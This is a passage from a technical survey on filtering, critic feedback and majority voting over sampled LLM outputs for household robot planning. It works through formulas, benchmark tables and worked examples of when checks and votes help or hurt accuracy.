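With the same check and a weaker model (p = 0.1), the figure falls to 18 per cent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves for t = 1 that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when the model is weaker.

The formula does not contain the number of draws, so further sampling cannot raise this figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a system that draws N candidates, returns a random accepted one, and returns nothing if the check accepts none. With s = pt + f(1 − p), the share of all candidates that the check accepts, it is

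success = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The table gives the success rate for p = 0.3 and t = 1.

| Wrong candidates accepted (f) | 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With one draw, the formula reduces to pt. A filter therefore cannot raise the success rate of a single candidate, and it lowers the rate if it rejects any correct ones. In Iyengar's example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, a model judged each proposed repair, and filtering a single attempt cut success from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. Checks on household plans also reject good ones when, for example, the list of names has "fridge" but not "refrigerator".

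The contest scores of Demirhan and Zadrozny allow a rough estimate for household plans. If every plan that reaches the goal also runs, an executability check accepts all correct plans (t = 1), and the execution success rate minus the task success rate is the share of plans that run but miss the goal.

| Output | Run to the end (%) | Reach the goal (%) | f | Chance that a plan that runs is right |
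|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action sequences, BEHAVIOR | 83.0 | 75.0 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Action sequences, VirtualHome | 79.6 | 68.9 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Subgoals, BEHAVIOR | 54.0 | 49.0 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Subgoals, VirtualHome | 79.5 | 61.8 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

Checking whether each plan can be executed would catch about two thirds of the wrong action sequences. Sampling until a plan runs would probably do worse than the last column suggests, because the extra samples go to the harder tasks, where a larger share of the plans that run will be wrong.

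Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in programming. They drew up to 200 solutions per task, accepted the first one that passed a small set of tests, and then checked it against a much larger set. The share of wrong solutions among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, since models solved the easy tasks early and the later acceptances came from hard ones. The results also imply that drawing more samples from a weak model will not bring it level with a strong one if the weak model's accepted solutions are right less often than the strong model's first attempt.

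They also penalised errors, scoring a right solution 1, a wrong one −c and no answer 0. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. Under the same scoring, returning a single accepted candidate that is right with probability q has an expected score of q − c(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds c/(1 + c). At c = 4 this threshold is 80 per cent, far above the 46 per cent in the example.

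Changing the model also changes f. Across 17 models on similar programming tasks, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong solutions from the weak Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a better model makes subtler mistakes. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because the better model also produces far fewer wrong solutions. If Vicuna-7B were right 10 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 85 per cent, then 88 per cent of Vicuna-7B's accepted solutions would be right, compared with 95 per cent of GPT-4o's. A builder who switches models should measure f again on a small set of tasks with known answers.

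### Generate and test with external critics

The methods described so far make no use of failed candidates. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the reason for the failure. In this design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of external programs, called critics, test it. If any critic rejects the plan, the system sends the reasons back to the model, which proposes another. The system returns only plans that every critic accepts, so its soundness depends on the critics, though its chance of finding a plan depends on the model.

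In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the design on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds per request. A format critic checked each answer first, and the content critics checked it only if its format was valid. The table shows the percentage of requests solved.

| Task | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
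|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meetings around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar appointments | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

Both models are long out of date. The comparison also favours the critics, which were the benchmarks' own marking code, because it sets ten checked attempts against one unchecked attempt. Gundawar and colleagues did not run ten independent samples through the same critics, so the table cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of extra tries.

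In their smaller experiments on calendar appointments, with GPT-4o-mini, telling the model only that its answer was wrong worked consistently less well than telling it why. Reporting only the first error worked about as well as reporting all of them. Asking for several solutions in every round raised the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6 to 87.4 per cent, so feedback and sampling work well together.

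The guarantee of correctness that Gundawar and colleagues claim for every output covers only what the critics test. In the meeting task, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the only critic that checks a plan's content tests for clashes of time and place. A plan with no clashes would pass even if it left out two friends it could have included.

In a newer variant, tested in *SokoBench* (2026) on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model does no planning and only writes the problem in PDDL, using action rules that people had written and verified. A parser reports any faults to the model, and a conventional planner then finds the solution. *SokoBench* reports that this is considerably slower than letting the model reason on its own.

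### When every candidate fails

A builder needs a rule for when every candidate fails, as all four milk plans did. A run of failures is evidence that the task is hard for the model, so another draw is less likely to succeed. Under the beta distribution fitted earlier to single household actions (α = 0.8, β = 0.7), the first draw has an average success chance of 53 per cent. After five failures in a row, the chance for the next draw is α / (α + β + 5), or 12 per cent.

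A better response depends on which check the candidates failed. If they all failed on form, constrained decoding or a second call that only reformats the answer should solve the problem. If they all named the same missing object, the prompt may lack the object list, or the object may not be in the room, and more draws won't help. If they failed on a precondition, the model can use the error message to repair the plan. Plan C fails because the fridge is closed at step four, so the model can keep the first three steps and add one action before the fourth. *CORE* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning in general, using a valid explanation of a failure to identify the decision that must change and the combination of choices that the search should never try again.

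Retrying is safe only if the check rarely rejects correct candidates. Suppose a share π of the rejected candidates are wrong, and a retry corrects a wrong candidate with probability R and makes a correct one wrong with probability D. Retrying then helps if πR > (1 − π)D. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every answer that an unreliable detector flagged raised the number of correct answers by only 8 out of 1,319 questions. An accurate simulator rejects only plans that cannot run, so π is close to 1 and a retry rarely replaces a correct plan.

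A sound goal check needs the starting state, the rules of the actions and a formal goal. A conventional planner needs exactly the same things, so wherever such a check is available, a planner can take over when the model fails, as long as the problem is small enough to search. Long BEHAVIOR activities with thousands of acceptable final arrangements may be too large.

If every candidate fails the checks, the right output depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a benchmark, a failed plan and an empty answer both score zero, so the builder may as well return the greedy output. Goal interpretation and transition modelling are scored by F1, so a partly correct output gets partial credit if it parses. A robot in a real kitchen should do nothing and ask the user, because a plan that stops halfway can leave the milk on the floor.

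## Counting votes when a plan can be written in many ways

When several candidates pass the checks, a vote can choose between them, but the program must first determine which candidates agree. Comparing their text doesn't work for plans and goals, because a model can write the same plan or goal in very many ways.

### How equivalent plans split the vote

*Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) gives the benchmark's goal for "wash dishes with dishwasher". The dishwasher must be closed and switched on, and it must hold a plate, a cup and the dish soap. The output lists the two states separately from the three relations, which allows 2 × 6 = 12 orderings. Each state has two fields and each relation has three, and JSON allows fields in any order, which multiplies the total by 2² × 6³ = 864. This one goal can therefore be written in 10,368 ways, before counting differences in spacing.

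Models produce some of these texts much more often than others, but a few common variants are enough to change the result. Suppose a model produces the right goal 60 per cent of the time, split evenly among four texts, and one wrong goal 25 per cent of the time, always in the same text. If votes are counted by exact text, each right text gets 15 per cent and the wrong goal wins.

Action plans vary in ways other than order. VirtualHome numbers its objects, so one candidate may use plate 12 and another plate 13. A third may add a harmless step, such as walking to a fridge that the robot is already beside. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, measured the effect on voting with commands for Bash, a text interface for controlling a computer. With five samples per request, the vote produced no single winner 86 per cent of the time. For example,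 "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl" do the same thing but count as different answers.

### The Structured Self-Consistency algorithm

Structured Self-Consistency, the procedure of Xu and colleagues, avoids this by counting canonical forms. It is short enough to write out in Python:

```
votes, first = {}, {}
for i in range(N):
    y = sample(model, request, T)
    z = canonical(y)
    if z is None:
        continue
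    votes[z] = votes.get(z, 0) + 1
    if z not in first:
        first[z] = y
best = max(votes, key=votes.get)
return first[best]
```

The function `canonical` returns None for a candidate that fails the schema check, and the loop skips that candidate. The table `votes` counts how often each canonical form appears, and `first` stores the first original output with that form. The program returns the original output stored for the winning form, because the simulator expects the model's format and the canonical form may have dropped details that the robot needs.

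The published algorithm has no branch for the case where every candidate fails, so anyone implementing it has to add one. Without it, `max` in the code above would stop with an error.

The canonical form also has to suit the type of output. The function can sort everything in a goal alphabetically, but sorting an action sequence destroys the plan. Parsing can also corrupt the sequence, which is less obvious. Xu and colleagues prompt the model to write the plan as a JSON dictionary whose keys are action names, in order of execution, but Python's standard JSON parser keeps only one entry per key. A milk plan contains two walks, one to the milk and one to the fridge. After parsing, only the walk to the fridge is left, at the start of the plan, so the robot tries to grab the milk from across the room. Reading the output as a list of pairs avoids the problem.

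### Five candidate goal lists

Suppose the request is "wash the clothes in the washing machine". The right goal is that the clothes are inside the machine and the machine is closed and on. The model produces five lists.

| Candidate | Goals in the order written | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | machine open; machine on; clothes inside machine | B |
| 2 | machine on; machine closed; clothes inside machine | A |
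| 3 | machine on; clothes inside machine; closing bracket missing | rejected |
| 4 | clothes inside machine; machine closed; machine on | A |
| 5 | machine closed; machine on; clothes inside machine; robot next to machine | C |

All five texts are different, so text matching gives each one vote and there is no winner. A program that settles ties by taking the first output would return candidate 1, which leaves the door open. The canonical function rejects candidate 3 and sorts the other lists alphabetically. Candidates 2 and 4 become identical, so form A wins with two votes, against one for each of the other two forms. The program then returns candidate 2 as the model wrote it.

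### What counts as the same plan

Sorting works for goals because their order doesn't matter. For plans, the builder has to define when two count as the same, and each definition will be wrong in different cases.

| Two candidates match if they have | Wrongly merges | Wrongly splits |
|---|---|---|
| The same set of items | Opening the fridge before and after putting the milk in | Lists that differ by one redundant item |
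| The same action skeleton (action names in order, without objects) | Putting milk in the fridge and putting it in the oven | Opening the fridge before and after fetching the milk |
| Logically equivalent formulas | Nothing, if the formulas are complete | "Closed" and "not open", unless the checker has a rule linking them |
| The same final state after simulation | Petting the cat and doing nothing | Plans that leave the robot standing in different places |

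Xu and colleagues call their voting "skeleton-based" but do not define the skeleton, so the table uses the most literal meaning. A safer version keeps the objects and drops only steps that make no difference. A program that ignores every walk will group a complete plan with one that lacks a necessary walk, and the algorithm may return the incomplete plan because it came first. Running the executability check before the vote prevents this. Similarly, the program should treat plates 12 and 13 as interchangeable only if they start in the same condition and are equally easy to reach.

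**Logical equivalence.** *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counts logically equivalent formulas as votes for the same answer. It translates commands for drones and robot arms into linear temporal logic, the notation that the Embodied Agent Interface uses for goals, and then forces a planner to obey the resulting formula. For example, "at every moment, the robot is not in the black room" and "there is no moment at which the robot is in the black room" are different formulas for the same rule. For each command, a language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases, and a second model, fine-tuned for translation, samples 10 formulas from each. SELP groups these 200 formulas with an equivalence test from Spot, a software library for temporal logic, and takes a formula from the largest group.

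A program can group equivalent formulas without a canonical form by comparing each new formula with one member of each existing group. Mathematical answers can also be written in several ways, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, and *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that the usual solution in mathematics is also a checker that compares pairs.

The table shows the percentage of commands that the system translated correctly.

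| Commands | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4 | 98.0 |
| Moving blocks on a table | 87.4 | 95.2 |
| OSM, an older public set | 92.7 | 96.6 |
| Cleanup World, an older public set | 91.0 | 96.0 |

On drone navigation, voting removed about five sixths of the errors. This is good evidence that equivalence voting works, but it has limits. Wu and colleagues do not separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of the vote. They also trained the translator on 22,662 examples, so the result does not show how much an untrained model would gain. The translator replaces place names with letters before translating, so the vote cannot catch mistakes in matching letters to places. The vote chooses the specification rather than the plan, so its closest counterpart for household robots is goal interpretation.

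**Same final state.** *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs. The method runs every candidate on the same test inputs, discards those that crash and compares the outputs. Each program's score is the total number of outputs it shares with each of the other candidates, and the highest score wins. Two good programs that differ on one unusual input still add to each other's scores, whereas requiring all outputs to match would put them in different groups. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a single attempt by a small Qwen3 model succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time. Choosing among 64 attempts by this score raised the figure to 41.2 per cent, and at least one of the 64 was right on 48.9 per cent of the problems. The method used the benchmark's test inputs but not the correct outputs.

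For plans, the equivalent is to run each candidate in the simulator and compare the facts that hold at the end. Partial credit helps here too, because a plan then loses little credit if the robot ends up standing somewhere different. The program should count only the facts that changed during the run. Most facts about a room stay the same whatever the robot does, so if they were counted, a plan that does nothing would agree closely with every other plan. Voting on final states is useful when there is a simulator but no reliable formal goal to test against.

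Even a perfect definition of equivalence leaves some correct candidates in different groups. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, point out that the accuracy of a vote depends on which responses agree as well as on how many are correct. They derive limits on that accuracy only for tasks where all correct responses reduce to one answer. BEHAVIOR goals don't meet this condition because each has thousands of acceptable arrangements. If six of ten plans are correct but split into three matching pairs, and the four wrong plans are identical, the wrong plan wins the vote.

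### Voting on whole outputs or on their parts

In the washing-machine example, candidate 5 had every correct goal and one unnecessary one, but it counted against form A as much as candidate 1 did. Element-wise voting avoids this by counting each goal separately and keeping those that appear in more than half of the valid candidates. "Clothes inside machine" and "machine on" get four votes out of four, "machine closed" gets three, and "machine open" and "robot next to machine" get one each, so the vote again produces the correct list.

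The methods give different results when candidates contain different mistakes. If three candidates each have the three correct goals plus a different unnecessary one, a vote on whole lists ties at one each. Element-wise voting returns only the three correct goals, a list that matches none of the candidates. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) describes the same contrast in an entry to a text-labelling contest, where nine models vote and a label needs five votes. If each model can name only one label, the votes may be split so that no label gets five, whereas if models can name several, each label gets its own yes-or-no vote.

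The advantage of voting on each part separately grows with the number of independent parts. Suppose a transition model has four actions, and each sample gets each action's rules right with probability 0.7, independently. A whole sample is then right 24 per cent of the time. With five samples and ties broken at random, a vote on whole outputs is right at most 43 per cent of the time, which happens when no two wrong outputs match. Voting on each action separately gets all four right at least 49 per cent of the time.

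Element-wise voting can fail on plans because their steps depend on one another. Suppose a one-handed robot is holding a cup and has to put the milk in the fridge. Three candidate plans begin by putting the cup on the table, in the sink and on the worktop, respectively. All three then open the fridge, grab the milk, put it in and close the door. Each way of putting down the cup gets one vote out of three, so element-wise voting drops them all and keeps the other four steps. The assembled plan fails at once because the robot's hand is still full, even though every candidate was correct.

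If each element needs more than half of the votes, any two elements that pass must appear together in at least one candidate, so "open" and "closed" cannot both pass unless some candidate contained both. The assembled output can still leave out a necessary step or include three elements that conflict only in combination. It is a new candidate, so the program should run all the checks on it. Element-wise voting suits goal lists and transition models, especially since the benchmark gives partial credit for them. For action sequences, voting on whole plans is safer.

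Launer and colleagues also tried a version of element-wise voting. They took the most common output for each test input, and possibly no single program had produced all of them. They used these outputs only as targets for training the model further, which worked about as well as training on the winning program's outputs (34.5 against 34.3 per cent on new problems). The targets are not a program, so they could not be returned as an answer.

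### When candidates rarely match

Some tasks allow so many different actions that candidates rarely match, even in canonical form. Soft Self-Consistency (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) replaces the vote count with a score and picks the candidate with the highest score. The score is the mean, minimum or length-adjusted product of the probabilities the model assigned to the candidate's tokens as it wrote them. This is best-of-N with the model's own probability as the scorer, as in the 2022 VirtualHome experiment.

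The main tests used CodeLlama-34B, an open model now long out of date, on Bash commands, simulated shopping (WebShop) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Samples | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 1 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Vote on identical outputs | 10 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| Soft Self-Consistency | 5 | 28.2 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
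| Soft Self-Consistency | 10 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 |

Soft Self-Consistency did better than voting on every benchmark with ten samples, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Results varied between runs by 2 to 5 points, which is more than the difference on Bash. The large gain on WebShop may have another cause, because the vote chose only a product number and left the colour and size to a single further run, while the scores compared complete purchases. The paper describes the single output as "greedy" but gives a temperature of 0.7 in its settings. In ALFWorld, the test closest to household planning, both methods sampled and chose an action at every step.

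In the arithmetic experiments of 2022, weighting votes by probability made almost no difference. Together, the results suggest that the model's probability is a weak signal, worth using when the votes don't settle the choice. Lei and Liang, who rank goal lists by average log probability, note that this score can also change with the order of the fields or the spacing. Rewriting every candidate in one standard layout before scoring can reduce this effect.

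Another option is to compare answers by similarity. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) distinguishes fixed rules for structured answers from grouping by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and warns that grouping can merge answers that differ. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) describes a method that adds six "summary tokens" to the end of each response, turns the model's internal values at those tokens into an embedding, and chooses the response most similar to the others. Only the tokens are trained, and the model's weights stay fixed. The method added at most 0.9 per cent to the running time. On short answers it scored within 0.3 points of an ordinary vote for all three models. On HumanEval, a set of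 programming problems, it raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 54.5 to 57.9 per cent and left that of Llama-3.3-70B unchanged.

Oh and Lee did not test plans, and similarity may work poorly for them. Two plans that differ only in "switch on" and "switch off" have almost the same text. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found that many wrong workflows that win votes are well formed but contain this kind of subtle error, such as the wrong tool or a wrong link between steps. Exact canonical forms distinguish these plans.

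### Ties

An odd number of candidates prevents ties only when there are two possible answers. Suppose a model produces the right plan 40 per cent of the time and each of two wrong plans 30 per cent of the time. Five votes will split two, two and one in 36 per cent of cases. Ties become rarer with more samples but do not disappear. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) used 50 samples per question and found ties in 7.5 per cent of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition, and in 0.8 per cent of runs on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

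The Structured Self-Consistency algorithm has no tie rule, so the outcome of a tie depends on the programming language. In Python, `max` returns the form that appeared first, which is effectively a random choice because the samples come in random order. Sorting the tied forms and taking the first is riskier because it always favours the same kind of answer. For example, it would choose an empty goal list over any other list tied with it. In the 50-sample study, the fixed rule favoured small numbers on AIME, but replacing it with a random choice hardly changed the results. With five samples, ties are more common, so the rule matters more.

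*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes three ways to handle a tie: return no answer, draw more samples until one answer leads, or choose at random among the leaders. It describes the random choice as only slightly worse than drawing more samples. Household planning offers better options because a program can test the tied plans. If a simulator is available, the builder should run one plan from each tied group and discard any that fail. If several remain, the greedy output can break the tie, as long as its canonical form is among them. When all the candidates differ, the vote provides no information, and the greedy output or a scorer is the natural choice.

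A stricter rule treats a weak win like a tie. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, an answer must get more than half of all responses, including invalid ones. Under this rule the washing-machine vote returns nothing, because two votes out of five are not a majority. On a benchmark that would throw away a correct answer, but a robot in a real kitchen could use the result as a reason to ask the user.

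## When the vote is right and when it is wrong

A correct vote count can still select a bad plan. Whether the vote selects the correct plan depends on how often the model produces it and on whether the model's wrong plans match one another.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a request has one correct plan and one wrong plan, and each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of candidates N, the vote is right when more than half of them are correct:

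P(vote right) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates out of N. With five candidates and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five correct candidates are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68 per cent of the time. With p = 0.4 it is right 32 per cent of the time. The table shows these percentages for other numbers of votes.

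| Votes | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 32 | 68 | 99 |
| 25 | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| 101 | 2 | 98 | 100 |

More votes help above one half and hurt below it, a result that mathematicians call Condorcet's jury theorem.

The p in the formula is the chance of solving one particular task, and using a model's average accuracy instead gives misleading answers. A model that solves half of its tasks 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent of the time averages 60 per cent. With five votes, it gets 99 per cent of the easier tasks right and 16 per cent of the harder ones. The average is then 58 per cent, slightly worse than a single draw, and it falls towards 50 with more votes.

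### More than two answers

Plans can go wrong in many ways, so a correct plan can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose the correct plan appears in 30 per cent of outputs. If the other 70 per cent are spread evenly over seven different wrong plans, at 10 per cent each, the correct plan leads. A vote among five outputs, with ties broken at random, then picks the correct plan 43 per cent of the time, and a vote among many outputs almost always does. If the other 70 per cent all give the same wrong plan, a vote among five picks the correct plan only 16 per cent of the time, and a vote among many almost never does.

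As N grows, the vote settles on the most probable answer, right or wrong. The speed depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up. With A possible answers and independent draws, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that

P(vote returns the most probable answer) ≥ 1 − (A − 1) e^(−Nγ²/2)

In the scattered example, A is 8 and γ is 0.2, so the formula guarantees a 95 per cent chance with about 250 votes. This estimate is cautious, because a normal approximation gives a number closer to 55. In both calculations, halving the margin roughly quadruples the votes needed.

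Bay and Yearick conclude that, as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is correct, and further sampling cannot raise that limit. They re-analysed samples that other researchers had drawn from a one-billion-parameter model, 256 for each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time. The vote levelled off at 45 per cent by about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88 per cent. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, so for more than half of the problems that the vote got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

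One suggestion is to draw roughly as many samples as the "effective number of answers", 1/Σp², where the sum is over the probabilities of all the answers. This works poorly when two answers are close. With probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent, the effective number is 2, yet the leading answer would need nearly 7,000 votes to win 95 per cent of the time. The margin between the top two answers is a better guide, and when it is that small, drawing enough votes to separate them isn't worth the computation.

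### Filtering before the vote

Checks change these probabilities before the votes are counted. Suppose that, for the milk request, 30 per cent of outputs are correct, 40 per cent never open the fridge and 30 per cent are malformed.

| Output | All outputs (%) | After a schema check (%) | After an executability check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 30 | 43 | 100 |
| Never opens the fridge | 40 | 57 | 0 |
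| Malformed | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The schema check removes almost a third of the outputs, but the wrong plan is still more common than the correct one. With five draws, the vote then returns the correct plan about 39 per cent of the time. The executability check removes the wrong plan, which raises this to 83 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five draws is correct.

If the model produces answer a with probability pₐ and a check accepts it with probability tₐ, the vote tends towards the answer with the largest pₐtₐ. A check that treats all parseable answers alike cannot change which of them is ahead, but one that rejects good plans can put a wrong answer ahead. Suppose 40 per cent of outputs are correct and 30 per cent share one mistake. The correct plan leads, but if a third of the correct outputs say "refrigerator" and the name check accepts only "fridge", the correct plan's share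 drops to 27 per cent and the mistake wins.

Malformed outputs may also be a sign of faulty reasoning. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the small model gpt-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call proposed one move, and the system kept sampling until one proposal was three votes ahead of every other. The system discarded any response that broke the format or ran past 750 tokens, and it solved the puzzle without an error.

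Part of the credit goes to the stopping rule. If only two answers compete, the chance that the correct one is first to lead by k votes is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each sample is right with probability p = 0.6 and voting stops when one answer leads by k = 3 votes, the vote is right 77 per cent of the time, after about eight draws on average. A fixed vote of nine is right 73 per cent of the time. At a 99.9 per cent success rate per move, an unchecked run of a million moves would almost certainly fail. With voting at k = 3 on each move, the whole run should succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time, provided that errors are independent.

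The votes' errors were not quite independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Chance alone would produce one or two in the whole puzzle, but the number was much higher when a program repaired badly formatted answers and accepted long ones. Discarding such answers reduced it. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90 per cent of the time.

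This is a reason to discard a malformed plan even when a program could repair it. The argument is weaker for household plans, which may be long nested structures where a missing bracket is less surprising than in the two short lines of a Hanoi answer.

### Help and harm

A builder choosing between the vote and a single greedy answer needs two numbers. The help rate is the share of tasks on which the vote corrects a wrong greedy answer, and the harm rate is the share on which it replaces a right one. It follows that

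vote accuracy = greedy accuracy + help rate − harm rate

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for two models of one billion parameters or fewer, using votes over five samples at temperature 0.7. They ran each model at 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits, on 200 school problems from GSM8K and 200 competition problems from MATH-500. All figures are percentages of problems.

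| Model | Problems | Greedy | Vote | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
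| Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the outcome changed on more than a fifth of the problems, but most of the gains and losses cancelled out, leaving a net gain of 1.5 points. The one net loss, with 14 problems harmed and 8 helped, is weak evidence of harm. If help and harm were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time.

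In 80 to 90 per cent of the harmful cases the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, and in 42 to 67 per cent the correct answer was among the five and lost. Keeping the greedy answer unless the winner has at least three votes would avoid most of the harm, but would also lose any help from wins with fewer votes.

Yang and colleagues instead tried a gate, a small classifier that uses the greedy output's probabilities and the question's length and layout to decide whether to draw more samples. It skipped 45 to 99 per cent of the votes and cut computing by 36 to 79 per cent, while keeping about 98 per cent of the accuracy of always voting. The accuracy figure is uncertain, because the lower ends of its intervals fall between 76 and 86 per cent and the gate's threshold was chosen on the same problems used to score it. The gate did not recover the accuracy lost when voting replaces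 a correct greedy answer with a wrong one. A perfect gate would have done so, beating always voting by the harm rate.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested somewhat larger models, drawing 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

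Both results can be true because gains and losses have different limits. When the correct answer is not the most common one, a single draw gives it less than half the time, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. When the correct answer is the most common one but appears in only 30 per cent of draws, voting can raise accuracy by 70 points. Bahuguna observed maximum losses of 47 and 46 points and maximum gains of 66 and 70. The headline percentages also give a question that drops from 5 per cent to zero the same weight as one that drops from 47 per cent. They compare the vote with a single random draw, so they are not harm rates in the sense used here. The Qwen result is more informative, because Llama-3-8B did barely better than guessing among four options.

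On these questions, agreement among the samples did not show when to trust the vote. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama. Bahuguna also tested a rule that drew eight samples, stopped if six agreed and otherwise drew 64. It saved 37 per cent of the samples for Qwen and 29 per cent for Llama, and left accuracy almost unchanged.

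### Why wrong answers agree

Wrong votes may agree because a model tends to give the same wrong answer to a question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tests this by simulation. For every question, it estimates from other runs how often the model gives each wrong answer, draws independent votes at those rates, and compares how often the simulated and real wrong votes agree. For five open models on GPQA and the AIME mathematics problems, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81 to 93 per cent on GPQA and 59 to 78 per cent on AIME. The rest may arise because 53 people collected the data using their own prompts. Sampling more answers from the same prompt will not remove a model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer.

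Models that write out long reasoning before answering are more accurate, but when they are wrong, they more often repeat the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same, and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 questions. On MATH-500, two wrong answers by the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 51 per cent of the time with reasoning and 38 per cent without. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks, and in all nine that could be limited to questions on which both modes made at least two errors.

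Reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the matching matters, because the share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 36.9 per cent to 13.6 per cent on average. Across the study's eight models, voting removed about a quarter of single-answer errors on MATH-500, with or without reasoning. When only a minority of samples were correct, the vote found the right answer 9.8 per cent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Turning reasoning on still gives better accuracy, but it is not a reason to trust a unanimous vote more.

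### Overriding the vote

Overruling a wrong vote in favour of another sampled answer can help only if the correct answer is among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a majority vote over 16 answers from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. The votes were right 78.4 per cent of the time. When a vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in only 43 per cent of cases, so even a perfect method for choosing among them would have corrected less than half of the errors.

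They then collected eight further answers and replaced the vote if at least k of the eight agreed on something else. Where the eight came from made a large difference:

- More reasoning from the same model raised accuracy by 0.7 points at k = 5 and by 0.1 at k = 6, and never changed a vote at k = 7 or 8.
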